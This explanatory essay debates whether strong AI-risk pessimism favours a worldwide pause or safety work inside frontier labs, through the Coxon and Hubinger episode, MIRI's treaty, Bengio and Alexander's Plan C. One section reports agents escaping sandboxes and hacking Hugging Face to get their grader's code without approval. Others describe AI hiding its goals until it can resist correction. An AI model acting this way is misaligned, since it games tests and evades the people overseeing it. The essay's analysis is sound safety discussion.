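# Does strong pessimism about AI risk favour a development pause or work inside the field?

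## One belief, two courses of action

Some researchers, executives and campaigners think advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, and for more than a decade they have disagreed about what someone who believes this should do. Some call for a halt to developing more capable systems and urge the people who build them to quit. Others take jobs at the companies that build them and try to make the systems safer. In September 2026, two employees of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, brought the disagreement to a mass audience when Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed about it but kept his job.

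Coxon announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. Most reports, including *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), date the posts to Tuesday 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates them to the Monday, apparently by mistake. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people in nearly every field, and "gambling with our lives".

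Coxon criticised the two companies for different reasons. Nolan quotes him as saying that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well but carry on because they expect every rival to behave worse. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake. He also said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems, and he left the industry.

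Most reports say only that Coxon spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic, but his time at Anthropic affects how much weight to give his account of it. Mills (2026), who interviewed him the day after the posts, reports in *Scoop* that he was there for four months. This is consistent with Mills's report that he left two months before his shares would have vested, since staff have to stay six months for that. He therefore joined around May 2026 and spent most of the three years at OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His charge of irresponsibility is therefore aimed at taking part in the race at all, rather than at misconduct he had witnessed. Critics suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to raise their valuations.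 That motive is hard to believe of someone who had just given up his stake in Anthropic, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He had replied by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Stanciuc. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said that he and his colleagues still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and were not obviously heading towards one.

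The word "here" limits Hubinger's endorsement to the claim he was answering. Coxon had said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger echoed that wording. He did not endorse the claim that neither company is acting responsibly, which is hard to reconcile with "trying its best". In a BBC report reprinted by Nairobi Law Monthly, he rates the risk from existing models as "low" but worries about AI that improves itself, though he did not explain how such a system would attack people. Gaydio quotes him as writing that this self-improvement "is happening faster than we thought".

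People in the field call an estimate like Hubinger's a P(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. These are judgments that can't be checked against a record of past extinctions, and they are easy to misread when they cover different periods. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of AI. But the survey question had no deadline and Hubinger's 10% covers only ten years, so his estimate is considerably more alarming than the matching figures suggest.

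Coxon and Hubinger hold only roughly the same belief. Both regard extinction as a real possibility within years, and both think that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. But Coxon's horizon was the end of the decade, while Hubinger's was the mid-2030s, and Coxon put no number on the risk in the post that Hubinger answered. There is no sign that Coxon left because he was more pessimistic than Hubinger. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes him as "optimistic about the potential for coordination", because he thought recent accidents had made it more workable for American companies to agree to slow down.

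Hubinger gave no reason in his reply for staying. Stanciuc, a reporter, infers that nobody at these companies thinks they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least, and that Hubinger accepts this reasoning while Coxon no longer does. The reasoning is common in the industry. It describes a race, in which each developer keeps going because it expects a rival to go ahead if it stops. Governments race as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that four days before Coxon's posts, President Trump told reporters in remarks about China that "whoever wins with AI wins". A person can take part in a race while wanting it to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported voluntary steps to slow down that same week, and on the Tuesday OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training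 a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

So the size of the danger alone is not enough to decide whether a worried researcher should leave. Coxon and Hubinger could agree exactly on how large it is and still disagree about what rivals would do next, whether a resignation changes anything, or whether it is acceptable to help build dangerous technology even when refusing would not stop it.

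### Two kinds of job

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of their staff do capabilities work, the research and engineering meant to make models more capable. Coxon was one of them. His speciality is pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing. Better pretraining produces a more capable model, whatever the researcher hopes people will do with it. Other staff do safety work, which includes research, testing and policy work meant to keep AI models from causing serious harm. Hubinger's field, alignment, is a branch of safety work.

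An accident at OpenAI shows what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that work through long tasks without supervision, in environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Over several months in 2026, more than 1,000 of them got out through at least one unknown software flaw. About 700 then followed a single agent in hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. According to NPR's account of the investigations, most of those agents were trying to get the source code of the program that would grade their tests. Some wrote that humans had not approved of what they were doing, but went ahead anyway. At most six considered alerting a person, and none did. OpenAI had no reliable way to make these capable agents use their abilities as intended, and no other company has one either. A second team leader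 at Anthropic, replying to Coxon in a personal capacity, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Coxon and Hubinger both fear that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, will make the problem grow faster than people can solve it. If each generation of models builds the next, progress could speed up and leave humans less time to notice and repair a flaw. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published figures showing that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Code is only part of research, and the figures do not show who chooses the experiments and judges the results. By August, however, Anthropic's own safety report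 was less confident than before in rating the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, and it noted "early signs of potential acceleration".

Self-improvement also makes the two kinds of work harder to tell apart. According to Nolan, both companies hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. If they are right, a pretraining researcher could claim to be helping with safety, but if they are wrong, the hope is an excuse for building dangerous models before knowing how to make them safe.

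The distinction still holds for most purposes, which makes Coxon and Hubinger an imperfect comparison. In Coxon's own view, his work added to the danger. Leaving removes his contribution, and the main doubt is whether someone else will do the work instead. Hubinger's work is meant to reduce the danger, so leaving has an obvious downside. The doubts about staying are less direct. Safety research may make models easier to sell, for instance, or respected safety staff may give the company a reputation for care that helps it race. One could consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger is right to stay.

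Coxon did not make this distinction. He addressed his appeal to any "lab researcher" and asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan reads this as a call to follow him in resigning, but Coxon asked for less than that, since an employee can call for different conditions without resigning.

### Labs and a moratorium from the same worry

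The phrase "it's happening anyway" has a history in the industry. In February 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line quoted in awestover's *AI xrisk*. That May, he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email later surfaced in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and several others founded in December 2015. Altman was already treating the technology as both a mortal danger and inevitable, and he concluded from this that careful people should build it.

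Some of OpenAI's staff later applied the argument to OpenAI. In 2021 a group of them left and founded Anthropic. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, they faulted OpenAI for its lack of focus on safety. In *Machine Gods*, Roose and Newton (2026) recall a company of fewer than 200 people in a cramped office, who obsessed over AI safety and treated business as an afterthought. By September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, and in November it went public in a record-breaking share offering. The effect of a resignation on the danger depends a great deal on where the person goes next. Anthropic's founders quit a lab over safety, as Coxon did five years later, but their departure added another company to the race.

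Other worried people concluded that nobody should build the next system yet. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. This is the best-known demand for a pause, or moratorium, which would halt the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until set conditions are met.

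The letter's terms were narrower than its reputation. The signatories wanted to stop only the training of ever larger models whose behaviour their makers could not predict, not AI development in general. They asked all the key developers to pause together, publicly and verifiably, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit. The letter's reasons included propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as extinction, so signing it did not imply a high P(doom). Another reason, that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", anticipates Coxon's point about private companies.

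No frontier lab paused. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, and in October 2026 he went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. Musk also signed, but he announced his own new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. In May 2023, though, all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and their companies went on training larger models.

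The letter called for a decision by companies and governments and gave individual employees no advice about their jobs. Supporting a pause and leaving a lab are separate choices, and some people make only one. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at the top AI companies petitioned the US government to support a mechanism that would "deliberately pace" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

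## The case for stopping and for leaving the labs

The most developed case for a moratorium comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked for two decades on the technical problem of aligning superintelligence. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, refused to sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. According to Business Insider, he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". In his own article, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could take at least half that long. He also wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. The Decoder counts this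 among the demands that made him one of the most controversial figures in the debate.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone on Earth to die if any group builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Soares looks considerably more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% covers the same length of time.

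### From unsolved alignment to a worldwide halt

MIRI's reasoning begins with how engineers make AI models. *The Problem*, published by MIRI in early 2025, explains that developers grow a model more than they design it. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Developers can reward behaviour they like, but they can't insert a particular goal or look inside to confirm which goal has formed. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you, where the tiger learns that certain actions bring the whip but still doesn't care whether you live.

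Today developers work by trial and error, finding out what a model does wrong and retraining it. MIRI expects this to fail with superintelligence, because the first serious failure could leave no chance to retrain. A system with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction, so developers would learn little from good behaviour in tests. It could harm people without hating them, because almost any large goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, and people both use resources and interfere.

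Alignment research is also slow. In July 2023 OpenAI admitted that its techniques would not work on systems much smarter than people, and it set up a team to find better ones. It disbanded the team ten months later, after a series of resignations. In MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add that developers have yet to solve far easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden material, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. MIRI doubts that a well-funded crash programme would catch up, because few people could tell a sound plan from one that would kill everyone, and many would have reasons to oversell their own. MIRI's staff can imagine the work taking several generations of researchers.

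If strong pessimism is right, the field needs time above all, and MIRI thinks only a binding international halt can provide it. When a cautious company stops, less cautious ones carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't make others stop, the next developer would probably need only a couple of years to catch up.

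The labs' main alternative is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were far more careful, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to trust these systems or get useful work out of them without trusting them. The rejection of this plan is probably the weakest point in MIRI's case. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up capabilities work, the gap between the two could close without decades of delay. Scher and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, but they say they don't fully defend their view that alignment is off track.

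Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer before stopping. They say nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would take much more intrusive policing.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't act soon, but the main premise of the treaty proposal is only that even a 10% chance is intolerable. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, calls the 10% view a "slightly weaker version" of his own and says it has become mainstream among AI researchers. Almost any alternative is worth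 trying if the chance is 90%, but at 10% it matters a great deal how much would be lost by halting and how likely the halt is to work.

### What the treaty would ban and how inspectors would check

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses the proposed agreement, which has fifteen articles. Signatories would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. Since nobody knows at what point AI development becomes dangerous, the agreement limits things that inspectors can measure, mainly the amount of computation used to train a model. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

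| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who monitor the run |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Under the 2023 letter, labs could still have trained models up to GPT-4's level, while MIRI would prohibit runs a tenth of that size. People could keep using existing models.

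Enforcement would work mainly through hardware, because AI chips are harder to hide than software. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and tip-offs to find existing chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

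The figure of 16 fits the training limits. An earlier version of the treaty on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, and about four years at a more realistic half speed. A hidden cluster just under the limit would therefore be poorly suited to training a banned model from scratch, but more useful for illegally improving an existing one, since it could reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months at half speed.

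Hardware limits alone would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, training would need only a twenty-seventh as much computation, and eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" that they accept reluctantly. They think governments could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview those researchers, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow uses would stay legal.

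The council in charge may be the weakest part of the inspection system. In the earlier draft, a majority of a 15-member council could order a short-notice inspection. In the later one, the council starts with only the United States and China and acts by unanimous consent, which, as MIRI summarises it, seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would still monitor each other through their own intelligence services, and a country with credible evidence of cheating could respond with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort it could launch cyber or military attacks on the site, so the plan still includes the airstrikes proposed in 2023, but under set conditions.

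The halt would have no fixed end. Conditions for lifting it might include an alignment field with years of proven success and broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would give up real benefits in the meantime, that the United States would lose its lead, and that governments could abuse the surveillance. But they argue that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a worse threat to freedom.

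They also admit that neither government wanted such a treaty in 2025. They propose smaller steps towards one, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of large training runs. MIRI is also trying to build public support, and in November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign with a video intended for cinemas. rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the advert does not define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone.

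Delay could make this version of the treaty obsolete. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that it would work "if implemented today", and they wanted a halt before AI could do much of AI research. A year later, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expected AI to speed up that research dramatically during 2027.

### Bengio's appeal to lab researchers

MIRI's treaty is a plan for governments. The best-known appeal to individuals is Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026). Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work".

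He begins by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on doing work he loved. He told himself that the danger was remote and that others would deal with it in time. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, he could no longer believe this, and he turned to reducing the risks.

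Bengio says he isn't judging people who stay at the labs. He grants that they have "real reasons to continue", above all that they have far more information and resources for doing good than the public does. But he asks them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of something that may be "pushing humanity towards the brink". He argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of getting the next model out. He quotes Coxon, who had resigned a month earlier, on colleagues who accept the race as a fact and try to make their own part of it safe.

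Bengio's comparison with his own past is a fair warning, since people with high salaries and company shares have strong reasons to believe that their work helps. But having a motive doesn't make their belief false, and Bengio had one too, because he was recruiting for his own organisation. He also doesn't explain why the advantages he grants insiders matter less than what they could do elsewhere. Safety work that doesn't slow the race enough may still slow it a little, or make the resulting models less dangerous.

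He is equally impatient with the companies' leaders. Bengio had just briefed the UN Security Council, where Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave speeches much like his. He quoted Altman's line that "we have a choice in front of us" and said that the chief executives don't act as if they believe it. He rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's argument that only it can be trusted to get there first. He also recalls the 1946 American plan to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. That precedent supports his warning about races, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty.

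The job Bengio offers is at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he launched in June 2025. It had raised about $35 million when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in April 2026 for *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. He writes that by October, Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million and he had a plan to secure billions more.

LawZero is working on a design that Bengio calls Scientist AI. Developers now train a model to predict what a person would write next, and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks the first stage teaches it human drives, such as self-preservation, and the second teaches it to please people. He would instead train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The training data would separate established facts from things that people have merely said. If many people say the Earth is flat, the model should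 estimate that they are probably mistaken. Such a model would have no goals of its own, and developers could use it to check other AI systems' proposed actions. Bengio believes he can later turn it into an agent that keeps its mathematical guarantees of safety.

The design is promising in theory, but as of April Bengio had not published the mathematics. He says the guarantees hold only if the training meets certain conditions, and that they don't protect against people who deliberately misuse the system. Critics told 80,000 Hours' audience that a competitive model costs billions and that this one may come too late, which is much what lab staff might say. Bengio replies that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is too high, so the approach is worth trying even without a guarantee of success.

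Working at LawZero could also mean building powerful AI. A Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would break MIRI's training limit unless inspectors made an exception. Bengio complains that OpenAI and Anthropic think they must stay at the frontier to do any good (Fortune, 2026), yet his own plan ends in a model that could compete there. LawZero differs from those companies in that it has no shareholders and intends to establish that its method is safe first.

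### Can someone inside sound the alarm?

Joe Rogero, who commented on a draft of MIRI's treaty, said in 2025 that several software engineers had asked him whether they should work at a frontier lab, and that he had always told them no. In his view, the labs mainly speed up progress towards superhuman AI, and most of their safety work enables or excuses that progress.

The argument he takes most seriously is that someone must be inside to warn the world if a lab is about to do something catastrophic. He agrees that such a person would be useful, but doubts that a new recruit could fill the role. Labs worry about leaks and will show their most sensitive work only to senior staff, especially as the stakes rise. Some of these senior staff already say in private that they would speak out, and a newcomer is unlikely to learn more than they do.

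A whistleblower also gets only one chance to give a warning, because managers can move them away from sensitive research even where the law prevents the company from firing them. An employee who knows this will want to save the warning for the right moment and may wait too long.

The right moment to act may never be obvious. Rogero expects no single event that everyone would recognise as the point of no return. He thinks there is already plenty of evidence that the labs are taking enormous risks, and it has not stopped them. A warning has to persuade politicians and the public, who may not be alarmed by a result that horrifies a specialist.

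Events in 2026 support part of this case. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that OpenAI's agents began breaking out in May, but the company gave only a partial account at the end of July. Outsiders learned in August that the incident was worse than the company had first implied. An early warning from inside would have been valuable, so insiders can be useful, but only someone who knew about the breakout and understood what it meant could have given one.

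The "one shot" argument looks weaker for people who warn about the general danger without leaking secrets. Nolan notes that earlier researchers had also resigned with warnings, and that the new element in September was public support from important staff still at Anthropic. Hubinger, one of those staff, used no confidential evidence and kept his job, so he could speak out again.

Rogero is less sympathetic to the other arguments for joining. He thinks that anyone good enough for a lab to hire as a researcher can already do good work elsewhere, and so does not need to join one to learn. He sees no realistic way for a new employee to slow a company down against its commercial interests. Some engineers say that if they refuse the job, someone less careful will take it. He replies that they are assuming they can make a real difference to safety inside and that nothing useful remains to be done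 outside, and he calls the second assumption plainly mistaken. He recommends that they work instead for policy groups or for independent organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

### Wanting a ban without telling everyone to leave

Bengio joined a public call to prohibit superintelligence, as BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports. He also tells researchers to leave the labs, partly because he doubts that governments will regulate in time, so his case for leaving doesn't depend on winning a ban.

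MIRI's case for a ban doesn't establish that anyone should resign, either. It makes resigning look less useful as a direct way to slow AI down. If rivals would overtake the whole of the United States within about six months of a pause, losing one researcher would hardly delay anything. The case for resigning therefore has to rest on what the person does next, the effect on public opinion, or the view that taking part is wrong in itself.

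A ban could also give some people a reason to stay. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would rely partly on researchers who report forbidden work, and those researchers have to be close enough to see it. Jurkovic wants labs to pause or slow down sharply within 6 to 12 months. To help bring that about, he says lab staff should give outside assessors as much access and staff time as they need to measure how quickly AI is taking over AI research and to gather evidence of the risks. He also wants some people to keep working on alignment in case the pause never comes.

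## The case for working inside the labs

Many people who defend lab work agree that the race is dangerous, but they expect it to continue no matter who leaves and think worried people should prepare for that. The blogger Scott Alexander published the most debated recent version of this argument on 31 October 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing the dangers of AI. His post drew a string of replies over the next five weeks.

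In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that worried companies and staff should stop now and warn the public, with no plan for what happens if everyone else carries on.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second choice is a pause that the most safety-minded companies agree to among themselves. He rejects the idea that, if both attempts fail, people should press the more careful side to give up alone.

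### Plan A, Plan C and burning the lead

Alexander borrowed his labels from the AI Futures Project, which has sketched several strategies for the arrival of very powerful AI. He sorts these strategies into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. Researchers would use it to work on alignment or on making people more intelligent, or governments would strengthen it until it could last indefinitely. MIRI's treaty would be one way to carry out Plan A.

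Plan C is for a world in which nobody gets that pause in time. It depends on companies that take the alignment problem seriously, which Alexander calls "alignment-pilled". Vitalik Buterin, who opposes the plan, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) as follows. The careful companies first get as far ahead of the careless ones as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to stop making it more capable. They then put all their effort into making one system safe and release it at the last moment before a careless company catches up. Alexander calls using up the lead in this way "burning" it.

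Alexander wants the companies to wait this long so that systems on the brink of superintelligence can help with the alignment research. Six months of work with those systems might achieve far more than six months with today's models.

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the timing. Alder is careful and six months ahead of Birch, which is careless. At its present speed, Alder will reach the brink of superintelligence in a year.

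| Month | If Alder follows Plan C | If Alder stops now for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder keeps going, six months ahead of Birch | Alder halts capabilities work and warns the public |
| 6 | Alder is still six months ahead | Birch draws level and keeps going |
| 12 | Alder reaches the brink, halts, and turns its best models to alignment research | Birch leads, six months from the brink |
| 18 | Alder releases its system just before Birch can release one | Birch reaches the brink and doesn't halt |

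Birch gets to the brink in month 18 in both columns, so in this simple picture Alder's early halt doesn't delay superintelligence. The halt changes who builds it and means that nobody first spends six months on alignment work with very powerful models. Anyone who accepts the picture has a strong reason to keep Alder in the race.

This picture assumes, however, that Birch moves at the same speed whatever Alder does. Birch might copy Alder's methods, or raise money more easily because Alder's products have impressed investors. Alder's progress would then bring forward the events of month 18, and an early halt would delay them. Alexander recognises that this matters. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assumptions on which Alexander thinks the case for SURA rests, and one of them is that racing uses up valuable time.

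Six months is also the most Alder could hope for. It doesn't know exactly how close Birch is, so if its estimate could be wrong by two months, it can safely count on only four. And if another careful company, Cedar, were one month behind Alder and refused to join the halt, Alder would have one month before Cedar overtook it. Persuading Cedar to stop would give Alder five more months, which is why Alexander considers agreement among the careful companies so important.

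Real leads may be much shorter. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is already following something like Plan C and expects it to have less than a month of lead time to use up. CA23 also describes a final step that the timetable leaves out. Birch could still build superintelligence a few weeks after Alder's release, so Alder's system would have to prevent that or protect people from the result. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy ends with a gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that would remove the danger from other developers. That would give one private company enormous power over everyone else, even if its system were perfectly aligned.

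Alexander himself calls Plan C dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right, but he defends it as the best plan he can think of for a world without a pause. CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed", grants that it is one of very few plans anyone has laid out in full.

### What quitting would cost the fallback

Alexander sees three demands in SURA. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if their company is better than its rivals. Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, carry on.

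Meeting any of these demands would make Plan C harder to carry out. A company that stops soon would have no lead to use, and one that loses its capabilities researchers would have a smaller lead. A company that loses its alignment researchers would have a weaker team to make use of its lead, and fewer people who would insist on halting when the time came. If the United States stopped alone, the lead would pass to another country.

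This reasoning defends much more than safety work, because Plan C works better the further ahead the careful companies are. It implies that even Coxon's pretraining work at Anthropic could have lowered the risk. That is harder to accept than the claim that Hubinger should stay, because alignment research may be useful whichever company wins, while faster pretraining at Anthropic helps only if the company later halts and uses its lead well.

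Alexander thinks people are giving up these advantages for an "infinitesimal" improvement in the chance of a global pause, or for none. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander even thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely. Alexander compares the situation to nuclear weapons. He would welcome a treaty under which every country disarmed, but he doesn't think any country should disarm while its enemies keep their weapons. The comparison suggests that SURA could make a global pause less likely because a company that has already stopped has little to offer its rivals in return for stopping too.

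Some invented numbers help to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 20%. Humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause, 40% if careful companies carry out Plan C, and 10% if careless companies lead. The overall chance of survival is then 50%:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

If all the careful companies stopped, the chance of survival under Plan C would drop from 40% to 10%. The chance of a global pause would have to rise from 20% to 50% to make up for the loss. But if Plan C offered only a 12% chance of survival with those companies still working, a rise from 20% to 22% would be enough.

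So Alexander's argument appeals most to people who think alignment is very hard but that a well-equipped team might manage it in six months. MIRI's staff can imagine it taking generations. To them, Plan C is little better than having careless companies in front, and even a slightly better chance of a pause would justify abandoning it. Extreme pessimism about alignment therefore weakens this case for taking part. Even the AI Futures Project, which supplied Alexander's labels, is closer to MIRI here. Lifland (2026) writes for the project, in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

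Alexander's account of how opinion changed is more moderate than his attack on SURA. He says that until about 2023, people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared mainly for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause after ChatGPT alerted the public, while keeping Plan C as a backup, but that the shift has since gone too far. He says newcomers either haven't heard of Plan C or suspect it is a plot by people who want AI to go faster, and longtime members scorn it.

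Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks most of the essay is poorly argued but accepts its central point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance of survival depends on what people do without one. He disagrees with Alexander about the effect of a modest amount of quitting and warning, which he expects, though he isn't sure, to help even if there is never a pause. He also points out that the right division of effort for the whole world doesn't tell any one person which part to take on. That seems correct, because a field that needs both campaigners and lab researchers can spare some of each, and one resignation would barely weaken Plan C.

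Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander argues against a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause, since a company could pause alone and resume if nobody followed. Alexander's arithmetic is much less persuasive against this kind of pause, because the company would risk only part of its lead.

Alexander also compares leaving a lab to deserting the Ukrainian army. He says war is evil, but he wouldn't ask a good country already at war to surrender alone. The comparison explains why refusing to take part can help the worse side, but unlike a Ukrainian victory, a win by the most careful AI company could still kill everyone. Pace and Vitalik also have moral objections to joining a race on these terms.

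### Research, influence and being there

People give at least three reasons for working inside a lab: to do research that needs the most capable models, to influence the company's decisions, or to be present at a critical moment. They often conflate these reasons, but each suits different jobs and fails in different circumstances.

The most straightforward reason to work inside a lab is the research it allows. Staff can study models before the public sees them, with more computing power, better equipment for experiments and expert colleagues nearby. They can also change how a model is trained and see whether its behaviour improves, which outsiders usually can't do with a leading company's model. This research could be valuable even if the researcher never changed a manager's mind, and even if Plan C failed.

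Some safety research can be done outside the labs, though. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes leaving in late August 2026 to join the independent tester METR, which had just published an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Benton believes competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, which is a good reason for some testers to work outside those companies. The research reason for joining a lab is strongest for people who need to retrain models or work on them before release, and weaker for those who investigate what has already gone wrong.

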